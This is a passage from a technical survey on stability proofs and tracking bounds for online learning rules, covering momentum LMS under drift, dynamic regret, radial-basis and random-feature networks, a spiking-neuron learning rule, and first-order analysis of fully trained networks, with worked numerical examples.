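A designer rarely knows ν and σ, but can use the prediction errors to judge whether the step size μ is right. In this model, successive errors are uncorrelated exactly when μ is at its best value. With μ = 0.01 their correlation is about 0.33, because the learner lags behind the target and tends to repeat errors in the same direction. With μ = 0.5 it is about −0.24, because the learner adjusts too much to each example, so the next error tends to have the opposite sign.

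When the target always moves in the same direction, the learner trails it by ν/μ, as in the earlier example. The square of this lag penalizes small steps more heavily than random movements do, and the best step in the last column is about 0.31. Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, assume only a limit on the mean squared movement, so their bound for SGD covers this case. Their best step is proportional to (ν/σ)^(2/3) rather than ν/σ, which gives 0.43 here. With ν = 0.001, their rule gives 0.02 and the rule for random movements gives 0.001, so the designer has to know the pattern of the drift as well as its size.

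### Slow drift, rare jumps and arbitrary change

Slow drift violates the assumption that θ* is fixed, but the movement per step is still bounded, ‖Δ‖ ≤ ν. Even so, the best weights can travel any distance over time. In the random model above, the typical distance of θ* from its starting point grows like ν√t, while M stays constant.

A small limit on the target's movement at every step rules out rare jumps. If the target jumps by 1 every 100 steps, the limit ν must be 1, and with μ = 0.2 the guaranteed error bound ν/μ is 5. Without noise, however, the error never exceeds about 1 and falls below 0.01 within 21 updates of each jump. A limit on the average movement, here 0.01 per step, describes this target better. The absolute errors after each jump sum to 1/μ = 5, so the average error is 0.05. A guarantee on the average error still allows an error of 1 immediately after each jump.

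Both limits exclude drift that keeps accelerating. If the target moves by 0.001t at step t and μ = 0.2, the lag grows like 0.005t and reaches about 50 after 10,000 steps. But fixed weights on the features 1, t and t² would fit this target exactly.

No learner can track arbitrary change. Wang and Amani Geshnigani (2020), in *Lecture 19*, give an example in which a fair coin sets each target to 1 or −1. The best available prediction is 0, which loses 1 in every round, while a sequence of weights chosen with advance knowledge of the coin flips would lose nothing. The data fit both noise around a fixed weight of 0 and a best weight that moves by 2 about half the time, so every tracking guarantee depends on an assumption about how much of the change is drift.

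### Why momentum complicates the proof

When a target jumps, it seems sensible to speed up while successive updates point in the same direction. Heavy-ball momentum does this by adding a fraction β of the previous change in the weights to each update:

θ⁺ = θ + μφe + β(θ − θ⁻),

where θ⁻ holds the weights one step earlier. However, V = ‖θ̃‖² can then rise even without noise or drift. Suppose that the feature is always 1, the best weight is 1, the learner starts at rest at 0, μ = 0.2 and β = 0.5. The weight reaches 0.99 after five updates, but its momentum carries it on to 1.07 after seven, and V rises from about 0.00007 to 0.005. The parameter error alone no longer determines what happens next, so the state has to include the last change in the weights, d = θ − θ⁻.

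Even with the larger state, the stability of momentum can depend on the order of the examples. For plain LMS with a small enough step, every update multiplies θ̃ by a matrix that never lengthens a vector, so the order cannot cause instability. The matrices for momentum can lengthen some states. For example, take a model with one weight, μ = 1 and β = 0.9. If the feature is always 1, the error dies out, and if it is always 0, the weight gradually stops changing. But if the feature repeats the pattern 1, 1, 0, an initial error of 1 grows in magnitude to 1.7 after three steps, 9.3 after 30 and more than 300 after 99. Plain LMS with μ = 1 would find the correct weight in the first update.

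The accelerated update by Gaudio and colleagues, mentioned earlier, avoids this problem in continuous time. Of its two weight vectors, θ makes the predictions and ω follows the gradient:

dω/dt = γφe,

dθ/dt = (b + 2γ‖φ‖²)(ω − θ).

The constant b > 0 sets how quickly θ follows ω. If b is very large, the two vectors coincide and the update becomes the ordinary gradient flow. The Lyapunov function is

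V = (‖ω − θ*‖² + ‖θ − ω‖²)/γ.

With e = (θ* − θ)ᵀφ, differentiating gives

dV/dt = −2e² − 4e(θ − ω)ᵀφ − 4‖φ‖²‖θ − ω‖² − (2b/γ)‖θ − ω‖².

Only the second term can be positive, and it is at most 4|e|‖θ − ω‖‖φ‖. The third term is there because θ follows ω faster when the features are large, and it completes the square:

dV/dt ≤ −e² − (|e| − 2‖θ − ω‖‖φ‖)² − (2b/γ)‖θ − ω‖².

The rate of change of the features does not appear, so V never rises, however fast they vary.

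In Gaudio and colleagues' simulation of an F-16's pitching motion, the higher-order update converged faster and oscillated less than the standard one. They also prove constant regret, meaning a fixed limit on the total area under e², but ordinary gradient flow already has this property. Both results assume that the target has no noise and that θ* is fixed. If θ* moves, dV/dt gains the term 2(θ* − ω)ᵀ(dθ*/dt)/γ, whose sign is uncertain for the same reason as in plain LMS.

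### Momentum LMS under drift

Jin and colleagues prove tracking bounds in discrete time for normalized LMS with heavy-ball momentum. Write A = μφφᵀ/(δ + ‖φ‖²) and η = vφ/(δ + ‖φ‖²). The stacked state (θ̃, d) then follows

θ̃⁺ = (I − A)θ̃ − βd + Δ − μη,

d⁺ = Aθ̃ + βd + μη.

Drift appears only in the first line, while noise appears in both with opposite signs. Without either, each step multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the features. For plain LMS this matrix is the identity minus a symmetric matrix, but with momentum it lacks this form, so the usual proof does not apply.

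Their first theorem is about products of these matrices. It assumes conditional excitation, with the window length h and the constant α defined earlier, and also that β is at most a fixed multiple of μ and that μ is small. The average size of the product then shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so the system without drift and noise is exponentially stable. The effects of past noise and drift fade at the same rate, which gives the tracking bounds. For arbitrary bounded noise and movements, this is the bound of order ν/μ + σ quoted earlier. For random noise and movements whose sums over n steps grow no faster than √n, the error is of order

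ν/√μ + σ√μ,

where ν and σ now measure how fast those sums grow. The exact formula for one weight has the same shape, since the square root of M is at most of this order for small μ. The second bound also covers noise and movements that depend on their own past, provided the dependence fades quickly enough.

The theorem applies only to very small step sizes. With six weights, α can be at most 1/6 for a window of one time step, and longer windows lower this limit. If β = 0.99μ, the theorem then guarantees the tracking bounds only for μ up to about 0.0004. At that step size, the guaranteed decay is so slow that the effect of the starting error could take about 170,000 time steps to halve. Jin and colleagues describe the limit on μ as sufficient rather than necessary and expect larger step sizes to work in practice.

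Their prediction theorem needs no excitation but adds projection. It assumes that θ* stays in a known box, that the features are bounded, and that the best weights move by at most ξ per step on average, which permits occasional large jumps. The noise must have mean zero given the past and a variance of at most σ². The long-run average squared prediction error is then at most

σ² + O(μσ² + β/μ + βσ + ξ/μ).

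The term ξ/μ is the average movement from the projection argument above. The first term, σ², is the noise that no learner can predict. If the target is fixed, the rest of the bound vanishes as μ tends to zero, provided β shrinks faster than μ. Every term with β increases the bound, so the theorem bounds the harm momentum can do but shows no benefit. In the first experiment, β was close to μ, so the term β/μ was close to 1, while the noise variance was only 0.01.

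### Does momentum help in practice?

That first experiment used six weights that stayed constant for 100 steps and then jumped, each by a random amount of up to 0.5 in either direction. Successive feature vectors were correlated, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 500 steps and ten trials, momentum LMS with μ = 0.1 and β = 0.099 recovered faster after the jumps and had lower parameter error than normalized LMS with the same μ and unnormalized SGD with and without momentum.

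The comparison does not isolate the effect of momentum, because momentum also makes the steps larger. Each update adds a fraction β of the previous one, so under a constant gradient the step size grows from μ = 0.1 to μ/(1 − β) ≈ 0.111. With so little noise and such large jumps in the target, a larger step probably helps by itself. The unnormalized methods were at a greater disadvantage, because with their step size of 0.001 each update removed about 5% of the error on the current example, compared with almost 10% for normalized LMS.

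The second experiment removed airport noise from speech recordings. Each method processed 30 utterances, one sample at a time, with a 50-weight filter that restarted for each utterance. The table gives the improvement in signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, for four of the six methods. The figures after ± are standard deviations across utterances.

| Method | Input at 5 dB | Input at 10 dB | Input at 15 dB |
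|---|---|---|---|
| RLS with forgetting | 3.92 ± 2.75 | 2.84 ± 6.70 | 3.08 ± 15.31 |
| SGD | 7.72 ± 1.47 | 6.39 ± 3.38 | 4.94 ± 7.38 |
| Normalized LMS | 7.86 ± 1.52 | 6.79 ± 3.29 | 5.69 ± 8.63 |
| Momentum LMS | 7.91 ± 1.57 | 6.86 ± 3.36 | 5.79 ± 8.78 |

At 10 dB, momentum added 0.07 dB to normalized LMS, or about 1.6% less error energy. The standard deviation across utterances was more than 40 times as large. Momentum could still have helped consistently, because some utterances are harder than others and every method processed the same 30. Checking this would require the difference for each utterance, but Jin and colleagues report only averages and spreads. Momentum LMS again had the larger effective step, 0.29 against 0.25. In a further test at 0 dB, increasing β improved the output up to a point and then made it worse.

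Sahu and colleagues argue that momentum usually harms tracking. They stack two states and use a Lyapunov function that covers both. In their bound, momentum multiplies the noise term by 1/(1 − β) and the effect of the starting error by 1/(1 − β)². The largest permitted step shrinks in proportion to (1 − β)². In their simulation, a learner with 100 weights followed a target that moved by 0.01 per step in a random direction. With a step size of 0.1 and a noise variance of 0.8, the squared tracking error was 4.1 for plain SGD and 401 for momentum with β = 0.99.

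Most of that gap comes from the effective step, which is 10 for β = 0.99. Three settings in their results have the same effective step of 0.1, and their errors are nearly the same:

| Noise variance | Plain SGD, step 0.1 | β = 0.5, step 0.05 | β = 0.9, step 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.63 | 2.45 | 2.36 |
| 0.8 | 4.11 | 4.02 | 3.90 |

The errors also rise nearly in proportion to the noise variance. That suggests momentum amplified the noise in this simulation, whereas Sahu and colleagues attribute the damage to lag. Momentum did reduce the error at a step of 0.01 with β = 0.5, from 1.04 to 0.34 at the lowest noise level. Plain SGD with a step of 0.05 had a slightly lower error, 0.29. At the two higher noise levels, momentum had a lower error than every plain run, but none of the plain runs used the equivalent step of 0.02.

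Their strongest theoretical claim is that any learner with fixed momentum must lag for at least a period proportional to 1/(1 − β) after the target changes. The claim covers only steps smaller than a multiple of (1 − β)², which at β = 0.9 means a hundredfold reduction. The example with the features 1, 1, 0 shows that a large step with strong momentum can diverge, which is a reason to reduce the step. But the lag in the theorem results from momentum together with that reduction. In the one-weight example with a steadily rising target, adding momentum without changing the step reduces the lag from ν/μ to (1 − β)ν/μ, just as a larger step would.

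Sahu and colleagues suggest handling abrupt changes by resetting the accumulated momentum when new gradients repeatedly conflict with it. They leave the analysis of this rule to future work.

### Regret against a moving comparator

The best fixed weights can be a poor standard when the target moves, as in the earlier example where it switched from 1 to −1. In another example from Wang and Amani Geshnigani, the target rises steadily from 0 to 1 over T rounds. The best fixed weight is about 1/2, and its total squared error is about T/12, or 833 for 10,000 rounds. LMS with μ = 0.1 lags the target by only 0.001, and its total squared error is about 0.01.

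In *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, Zinkevich (2003) introduced the analysis of online gradient descent for arbitrary sequences of convex losses. He also compared the learner with a moving sequence of weights u(1), …, u(T). The dynamic regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the sequence, and it depends on the path length P, the total distance the sequence travels.

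The proof is the projection argument again, with V = ‖u − θ‖². Let g be the gradient of the current loss f, with length at most G, and let η be the step size. A projected gradient step changes V by at most −2ηgᵀ(θ − u) + η²G². Convexity gives f(θ) − f(u) ≤ gᵀ(θ − u), and each movement of u raises V by at most 2D times its length. Adding up over T rounds gives

dynamic regret ≤ D²/(2η) + DP/η + ηTG²/2.

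With the best η, this equals G√(T(D² + 2DP)). In the rising-target example, D = 1, G = 2 and P is about 1, so the bound for 10,000 rounds is about 346. The best η corresponds to μ ≈ 0.017, and LMS with that step would lose about 0.3. The bound is loose because it must hold for every sequence of convex losses with the same D, G and P.

The best step size depends on the path length P, which the learner does not know in advance. A step size proportional to 1/√T gives a bound of order (1 + P)√T, which grows faster with P than necessary. In *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018) proved that the best possible order is √(T(1 + P)) and achieved it with a method called Ader. It runs several gradient-descent learners in parallel, each with twice the step size of the one before, and averages their weights, favouring learners with lower past losses. Ader needs only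 11 learners for a million rounds, and an improved version computes one gradient per round.

The best weights for each single round can be a poor standard for judging the learner. If the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, those weights follow the noise, and a learner that imitates them overfits.

Their lower bound applies to every algorithm. If the comparator moves by a fixed amount per round, P and the unavoidable worst-case regret both grow in proportion to T. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) calls it well known that dynamic regret cannot in general grow more slowly than T. *Accelerated Proximal Gradient Method for Non-Strongly Convex Time-Varying Optimization* (2026) therefore bounds the excess loss in each round when the change is gradual but never stops, a guarantee that resembles ultimate boundedness.

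A designer who knows something about the drift can reduce the path length. Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Hall and Willett that uses a model of how the comparator moves and measures only its departures from that model. If the model includes a rise of 0.1 per step, a target that rises by exactly that amount has a path length of zero.

A dynamic regret bound does not require persistently exciting features, but it does not limit the error in the weights, as *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) notes about its own bound. The regret proof also requires a bounded set of weights, and a random walk eventually leaves any such set. With persistently exciting features, LMS can track that walk indefinitely with a bounded mean squared error, as the formula for one weight shows.

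## Nonlinear models with a fixed hidden layer

The proofs so far cover models that predict with a weighted sum of features. A neural network with one hidden layer also predicts with a weighted sum, ŷ = θᵀφ(x), but it computes the features itself. Hidden unit j computes φⱼ = ψ(aⱼᵀx + bⱼ), where aⱼ are its inner weights, bⱼ is a constant and ψ is a nonlinear function. Ordinary training adjusts the inner weights along with the output weights θ, so the features change as the network learns, and the identity e = θ̃ᵀφ, on which the basic proof depends, no longer holds.

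Freezing the inner weights makes the features fixed functions of the input, so the model is linear in its remaining parameters and the one-step decrease of V = ‖θ̃‖² holds as before. However, the model usually loses realizability, because a finite set of features chosen in advance rarely fits the true relation exactly. The analysis treats the misfit as a disturbance v.

### Radial-basis networks

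The classical fixed features are radial basis functions. Each hidden unit has a centre c in the input space and responds most strongly to inputs near it, typically as exp(−‖x − c‖²/w²) for some width w. *A Novel Adaptive Formation Control Strategy for Teams of Unmanned Vehicles* (2025) uses the standard result that enough such units can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region with an error below some limit ε*. On that region |v| ≤ ε*, so the dead zone, projection and leakage from the section on noise all apply.

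In *Stable Recursive Identification Using Radial Basis Function Networks*, Sanner and Slotine (1992) pointed out that the methods developed for controlling machines with these networks also give stable online learners, in both continuous and discrete time. They saw the discrete version as a model of how neural networks learn functions in general.

The guarantee does not hold outside the region. Suppose the target is x², the centres are −1, 0 and 1, and every width is 1. At x = 4 the largest feature is about 0.00012, so the network predicts almost 0 where the true value is 16. An LMS step with μ = 0.3 changes the nearest weight by only 0.0006, which does little harm. A normalized step with μ = 1 and a negligible δ changes it by about 130,000 and ruins the predictions at every input the network had already learned. Setting δ = 0.01 reduces the change to 0.2.

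In control, the network's inputs usually include the machine's own state. The proof that the controller works assumes that this state stays in the region, but the state stays there only if the controller works. *Nonparametric adaptive control and prediction* (2021) describes two ways to avoid this circularity. The designer can choose a region large enough to contain every error that may occur during adaptation, or fix the region beforehand and add sliding-mode control, which forces the system to stay inside. Sanner and Slotine (1993), in *Stable adaptive neural network controller*, patented a design of the second kind, in which the network adapts within the normal operating range and other types of control take over outside it. A predictor has no such backup because it cannot choose its inputs, but it can stop updating when no feature is active.

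The number of units needed to cover a region with a grid grows exponentially with the input dimension. With ten centres per dimension, two dimensions need 100 units and six need a million. Covering a region also makes persistence of excitation hard to satisfy, because each input excites only the units centred near it. But if the input follows a continuous path that keeps returning close to where it has been, the features centred near the path are persistently exciting. The weights of those units can therefore converge, up to the approximation error, and the network learns the function along the path but not elsewhere.

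Even when the features are fixed, a Lyapunov function V can shrink while the predictions stay poor. *Lyapunov-Theory-Based Radial Basis Function Networks for Adaptive Filtering* (Seng, Man and Wu, 2002) defines V as the squared error after the update. Its rule chooses each step so that this error is exactly κ times the previous one, for a constant κ below 1, so V shrinks geometrically for any targets. With a single feature that is always 1 and a target that alternates between 1 and −1, the error after the update tends to zero, but the prediction error tends to 2 in magnitude, twice that of a learner that always predicts 0.

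Seng and colleagues also tested the rule on 10,000 samples of speech, with 50 centres and the previous 50 samples as input. They reported a signal-to-error power ratio of 23.11 decibels, against 14.71 for the best earlier method they list. However, they define the error in that ratio using the updated weights. If they computed it that way, the comparison is unfair to methods that predict each sample before updating on it.

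### SG-ELM: random features and a Lyapunov proof

An extreme learning machine draws its hidden-layer weights at random, keeps them fixed, and trains only the output weights. The usual online version trains them by RLS. Janakiraman and colleagues proposed SG-ELM, which uses a gradient update instead.

For a model with several outputs, the output weights form a matrix W with one column per output, and the update is

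W⁺ = W + Γφeᵀ,

where Γ is a matrix of step sizes. The proof assumes that some W* fits every example exactly. With W̃ = W* − W, the Lyapunov function is V = tr(W̃ᵀΓ⁻¹W̃), where tr, the trace, adds up the contributions of the outputs. If Γ = μI, this is the total squared weight error divided by μ. The same algebra as in the basic proof gives

V⁺ − V = −(2 − φᵀΓφ)‖e‖².

V therefore cannot rise if φᵀΓφ < 2 on every example. The paper instead requires the largest eigenvalue of Γ to be below 2, which is enough only if ‖φ‖ ≤ 1. For example, with 100 hidden units that all output 1 and Γ = 0.05·I, the largest eigenvalue is only 0.05, but φᵀΓφ is 5 and each update multiplies the error on its own example by −4. The paper's second condition, a largest eigenvalue below 1, is meant to ensure that the squared errors have a finite sum. It has the same problem, because the argument needs φᵀΓφ ≤ 1.

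The experiments stayed far below the limit. The regression model had 100 hidden units and Γ = 0.0008·I, so φᵀΓφ is at most 0.08 if the hidden outputs lie between −1 and 1.

Janakiraman and colleagues conclude that the prediction error tends to zero, that the weights settle at constant values, and that these are the true values only if the inputs are persistently exciting. Their proof does not establish that the weights settle. It shows that the change in the weights per update tends to zero, but small changes can add up. With two weights and μ‖φ‖² = 1, suppose that the feature vector at each step t, starting from t = 2, is chosen so that the update turns the parameter error by an angle of 1/t radians. Each update shortens the parameter error by the factor cos(1/t), and the product of all these factors is about 0.72, so the parameter error does not shrink to zero. The prediction error tends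 to zero because the angles do, but the angles have an infinite sum, so the weights circle the true values forever. The first lap takes about 800 steps and the second more than 400,000. The weights do stay bounded, which is the property a controller needs most.

None of these conclusions covers a target that the network cannot fit exactly. An earlier paper did allow for one: Janakiraman and Assanis (2012), in *Lyapunov Method Based Online Identification of Nonlinear Systems Using Extreme Learning Machines*, used random features in a state estimator like the one for the oven, with V = ½e² + ½‖W̃‖². For a single state that decays at rate a, and an approximation error of at most ξ, they obtained

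dV/dt ≤ −ae² + ξ|e|,

so V is sure to fall only while |e| > ξ/a. Janakiraman and Assanis argue that more hidden units make ξ as small as desired. For any given network, however, ξ is fixed, and once |e| is below the threshold the weights can drift. A larger a lowers the threshold, but it also changes the function the network has to learn, because the designer adds az to the right-hand side of the equation for the state z and leaves the network to fit the rest.

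In simulations, this estimator had a normalized error of 0.094 on a motor and 0.065 on the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic example. The RLS version had errors of 0.464 and 0.209. Some of the gap may come from the estimator's built-in decay rates of 50 or more, which suppress errors regardless of the weights.

### The engine experiment

Janakiraman and colleagues applied SG-ELM to a petrol engine that ignites its fuel by compression instead of a spark. Such engines burn less fuel and emit less, but they run stably only in a narrow range, so a controller needs forecasts. The network predicted the next cycle's work output and combustion timing from three control inputs and the current values of both quantities. The researchers fitted initial weights to about 800 cycles. SG-ELM and RLS both started from these weights and then learned from about 11,000 cycles, one at a time. The researchers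 then froze the weights and tested one-step forecasts on 5,100 new cycles and longer forecasts, in which the model used its own predictions as inputs, on about 600 cycles.

| Model | Training time (s) | One-step error | Multi-step error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.35 | 0.2004 | 0.1664 |
| Random features, RLS | 3.38 | 0.0957 | 0.1024 |
| Random features, SG-ELM | 0.73 | 0.1047 | 0.0939 |
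| Random features, trained offline | – | 0.1015 | 0.1003 |

The errors are root-mean-square values on outputs scaled to run from −1 to 1. The three models with random features had half the linear model's one-step error. They differ from one another by less than 10%, and the differences change sign between the two tests, so on this evidence they are equally accurate. SG-ELM trained about 4.6 times faster because it has no 100-by-100 matrix to update. But RLS needed only about 0.3 milliseconds per cycle, and a cycle lasts 67 milliseconds at the test speed of 1,800 revolutions per minute. The faster training would matter on a slow onboard computer or with a much larger network.

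The methods differed most in the size of their weights, whose norm ended at 3.71 for SG-ELM and 16.64 for RLS. Janakiraman and colleagues read SG-ELM's smaller norm as a sign of stability and of a simpler model that should generalize better. Slow learning is at least part of the explanation. In a direction where the squared feature component averages 0.01, a step size of 0.0008 leaves about 92% of the initial weight error after 11,000 cycles, so SG-ELM hardly moved its weights in weakly excited directions. RLS moved its weights much further, but it did not become unstable and it predicted as well as the other methods.

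The stability theorem does not explain the bounded weights either, because it assumes an exact fit and even the offline model was off by about 0.1. The one-step inequality with a disturbance v does explain them, since it limits growth in the squared weight error to μv² per update. With μ = 0.0008 and v of about 0.1, the whole training run could have added no more than 0.09 to the squared error. An hour at the same speed could add 0.43, and a thousand hours could add enough for a weight error of about 21. Random noise would add much less than this worst case. Still, SG-ELM has no dead zone, projection or leakage, and a test covering 12 minutes of engine cycles is too short to show that it doesn't need any of them.

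In a second test, networks with ten hidden units learned to predict whether the next cycle would be stable or would misfire or burn irregularly. Unstable cycles were rare, so the update gave them more weight. About 620 of the 6,200 test cycles were unstable. The reported rates imply that SG-ELM missed about 140 of these and raised about 70 false alarms, while RLS missed about 100 and raised about 930. SG-ELM scored 0.879 and RLS 0.834 on the paper's summary measure, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, but a designer who mainly wants to avoid misfires might prefer RLS.

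Janakiraman and colleagues acknowledge that they found the step size by trial and error, that it strongly affected accuracy, and that convergence can be slow, especially with several outputs. RLS needs no tuning once it has good starting values.

### A learning rule for spiking neurons

Brains also have to make predictions, such as how an arm will move after a motor command. In *Predicting non-linear dynamics by stable local learning in a recurrent spiking neural network*, Gilra and Gerstner (2017) looked for a rule by which simulated neurons, which communicate in brief pulses called spikes, could learn to make such predictions. They wanted the rule to be local, meaning that each connection changes using only signals available at that connection. Backpropagation through time, the standard method for training networks with feedback loops, is not local.

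Their network has a layer that represents the command and a recurrent layer, whose neurons also send spikes to each other. A fixed set of readout weights turns the recurrent activity into a predicted state. Learning changes the connections from the command layer and those within the recurrent layer, so the hidden layer is not frozen in the literal sense. Strong feedback does the job of freezing. The prediction error returns to the recurrent neurons through fixed random weights, multiplied by a large gain k, and this forces the network to follow the true state from the start. The output is roughly

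k/(k+1) × the true state + 1/(k+1) × what the network produces by itself.

With k = 9, a network outputs 90% of the true state even when its learnable weights are all zero. Because its activity is close to that of a perfectly trained network, the activity hardly depends on the weights being learned and can serve as a fixed feature vector.

Let eᵢ be the smoothed error signal that reaches neuron i, Sⱼ the smoothed spikes of neuron j, w̃ᵢⱼ the error in the weight of the connection from j to i, and τ the time constant of the connections. Gilra and Gerstner derive

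deᵢ/dt ≈ −((k+1)/τ)eᵢ + Σ w̃ᵢⱼSⱼ, summed over j,

which is the oven's equation again, once per neuron. They take V = ½Σeᵢ² + Σw̃ᵢⱼ²/(2η). Differentiating gives a cross term eᵢw̃ᵢⱼSⱼ of unknown sign for each connection, and exactly one choice of update cancels all of them in the way that Lindorff and Carroll's redesign did:

dwᵢⱼ/dt = ηeᵢSⱼ.

The remaining terms give dV/dt = −((k+1)/τ)Σeᵢ², so the error converges to zero by Barbalat's lemma. The learning rule is local because it multiplies the sending neuron's activity by an error signal already present in the receiving neuron. The derivation does not use a gradient.

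The most restrictive of the proof's several assumptions is that some set of weights reproduces the true system exactly. The proof also assumes, without showing it, that the weights stay bounded, which is required for the approximation behind the error equation. Gilra and Gerstner acknowledge both assumptions and warn that an imperfect fit could make the weights drift. In their simulations, any drift had no visible effect on the error over 100,000 seconds of simulated time, about 28 hours. The simulations smoothed the error over 200 milliseconds, whereas the proof uses the 20-millisecond filter of the connections.

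A low error during learning is weak evidence that the weights are right, because feedback supplies most of the output, so the network should be tested with feedback switched off. In that test, networks with 3,000 to 5,000 neurons per layer reproduced a nonlinear oscillator and a two-joint arm for a few seconds, long enough to plan a short movement. On the Lorenz system, which is chaotic, individual trajectories inevitably diverged from the true ones, but the overall shape of the motion was right. When the system to be learned was another spiking network, so that an exact fit existed, learning was faster and the weights came close to the true ones.

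In further tests, the network did about as well with only a quarter of the connections after twice the learning time. It failed to learn with completely random readout weights, because the feedback and the readout have to match well enough that an error fed into the network is read out roughly k times larger.

### Features learned offline, weights adapted online

Random features are cheap, but features trained on past data should fit better. Li and Guo (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction Theory Combining Offline and Online Learning*, analysed a design that divides the work. Offline, a learner fits the inner parameters α to stored data from a source system. Online, it freezes the estimate α̂ and adapts only the output weights β by projected, normalized LMS, while the true output weights of the new target system may drift. The target is then

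y = βᵀφ(α̂, x) + ε + w,

where ε is the error due to imperfect features and w is noise. The Lyapunov function is the squared error in β, and the proof handles drift with the projection argument from the previous section.

The resulting bound on the average squared prediction error has three parts:

| Part | Source of the error | When it vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch | New inputs are distributed differently, or new output weights rely on features that the source system did not test | The shift is negligible and the source systems cover the new weights |
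| Optimization | Offline training stopped short of the best fit | Training finds the best fit |
| Estimation | Limited training data, drift, the starting error, and noise | Never, because the noise remains |

Past data from several source systems can remove part of the mismatch. Suppose there are two features and the source system has output weights (1, 0). The offline data contain no information about the second feature, so if the target system has weights (1, 1), any error in that feature enters the predictions in full. Data from a second source system with weights (0, 1) would have provided that information. Li and Guo show that this part of the mismatch vanishes whenever the target system's weights are a combination of the source systems' weights, even if α̂ never converges to the true α.

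For arbitrary bounded disturbances, the noise term in the bound is at least four times the average squared noise, so the theorem cannot guarantee near-optimal prediction. For noise with mean zero given the past, Li and Guo prove a sharper result, in which the long-run error is within any chosen margin of the noise level, but only if the drift and the mismatch die out and offline training is accurate enough. If the drift never stops, the bound still contains a drift term multiplied by a constant that grows as the steps get smaller.

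Online adaptation is useful even when the optimal output weights change very slowly. If an optimal weight increases by 1/(t+1) at step t, it has moved almost 10 after 10,000 steps and will eventually pass any limit, so a model frozen after offline training becomes arbitrarily bad. At step 10,000 the weight moves by only 0.0001, which LMS can easily track.

A poor starting point can cause large early errors, so Li and Guo run many LMS learners from different starting weights and average their predictions, weighting each by its learner's past losses, as Ader does. Their simulation used 500 learners and a source system whose output weights differed from the target's. The average beat a single learner with a poor start, and online adaptation eventually beat frozen output weights, even though the offline estimate of the inner parameters stayed wrong. The target's weights settled during the run,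 so the simulation tested adjustment to a new system more than tracking of a changing one.

### Rewriting any smooth model as a linear one

Jin and colleagues take a more radical route, which involves no hidden layer. Let f be any differentiable function of the input x, and choose a reference input x₀. Moving in a straight line from x₀ to x, the function changes by the average slope along the way times the distance:

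f(x) = f(x₀) + A(x)ᵀ(x − x₀), where A(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x₀ + s(x − x₀)) ds.

The equality f(x) = f(x₀) + A(x)(x − x₀) is exact when A(x) is the average slope of f between x₀ and x. The right side has the form θᵀφ, with features 1 and x − x₀ and weights f(x₀) and A(x). For f(x) = x² and x₀ = 0, the average slope is x, so the "linear" model is y = θx with θ = x. Jin and colleagues suggest that this representation may explain why LMS often works on nonlinear problems.

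The exact linear form has weights that depend on the input, so it helps only if those weights move slowly enough for the drift bounds to be informative. If the weights may move freely, any sequence of targets, even the coin flips of the previous section, has an exact linear form, with a single feature that is always 1 and a weight equal to the current target. Jin and colleagues do not check whether the weights move slowly enough.

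If f is fixed and its slope changes by at most L per unit of distance, then A changes by at most L/2 times the distance the input moves, so the drift is at most proportional to the input's speed. For y = x² with inputs between −1 and 1, L is 2, and A moves exactly as far as the input does. With μ = 1 and the weight confined to the same interval, the projection argument limits the long-run average squared error to 4 times the input's average movement per step.

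| Inputs between −1 and 1 | Average movement per step | Bound on the mean squared error | Error of always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random draws | 0.67 | 2.7 | 0.20 |
| A sine wave that repeats every 10,000 steps | 0.0004 | 0.0016 | 0.375 |

The bound is useless for the random inputs, since a learner that ignores the data is guaranteed to do better. It is a strong guarantee for the slow wave. Sampling a smooth signal twice as often halves the movement per step and so halves the bound, whereas independent draws stay equally far apart at any sampling rate. Sensor readings from a machine may therefore change slowly enough for the bound to be useful, but a shuffled stream of unrelated customers or images will not. Noise makes the requirement stricter because it calls for a smaller μ.

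Even on the slow wave, the learner fits only the average slope for the current input, not the function x². It loses that slope as the input changes, so it has to relearn the same weight when the wave returns to x = 1. A model with the fixed feature x² would need to learn its weight only once.

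## Neural networks that learn in every layer

A network with a frozen hidden layer can use only the features that a designer chose, drew at random or trained beforehand. If every layer learns online, the identity e = θ̃ᵀφ holds only approximately, and a stability proof has to show that the approximation error raises the Lyapunov function by less than the update lowers it.

### The first-order expansion

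Let Φ(x, θ) be the network's output, and let φ now stand for its gradient with respect to all the weights, computed at the current weights. (With several outputs the gradient becomes a matrix, the Jacobian.) If some weights θ* fit every example, expanding Φ(x, θ*) around the current weights gives

e = θ̃ᵀφ + R, with |R| ≤ ½c‖θ̃‖²,

where c limits the second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Halving the weight error halves θ̃ᵀφ but divides the limit on the remainder R by four.

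For the two-weight network ŷ = w₂w₁x from the discussion of Online Active Learning, the gradient with respect to (w₁, w₂) is (w₂x, w₁x), and the remainder R is exactly w̃₁w̃₂x. The table shows gradient flow from five starting points when x is always 1, the target is 6 and θ* = (2, 3).

| Starting weights | e | θ̃ᵀφ | R | Final weights | ‖θ̃‖² at start | ‖θ̃‖² at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
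| (1.9, 2.9) | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 | (2.02, 2.98) | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| (1, 2) | 4 | 3 | 1 | (2.16, 2.77) | 2 | 0.08 |
| (−1, −1) | 5 | −7 | 12 | (−2.45, −2.45) | 25 | 49.5 |
| (1, −1) | 7 | 3 | 4 | (0, 0) | 17 | 13 |
| (0, 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 | (0, 0) | 13 | 13 |

Near θ* the remainder hardly matters. From (−1, −1) it outweighs the first-order part, which has the wrong sign, and ‖θ̃‖² doubles. The network still ends with a perfect fit, because the weights have moved to a different solution. From (1, −1) the opposite happens: ‖θ̃‖² falls, but the weights stop at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero and the error is permanent. (A start at (1, −0.99) would eventually escape.)

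### What the remainder does to V

For the gradient flow dθ/dt = αφe and V = ½‖θ̃‖²,

dV/dt = −α(θ̃ᵀφ)² − α(θ̃ᵀφ)R.

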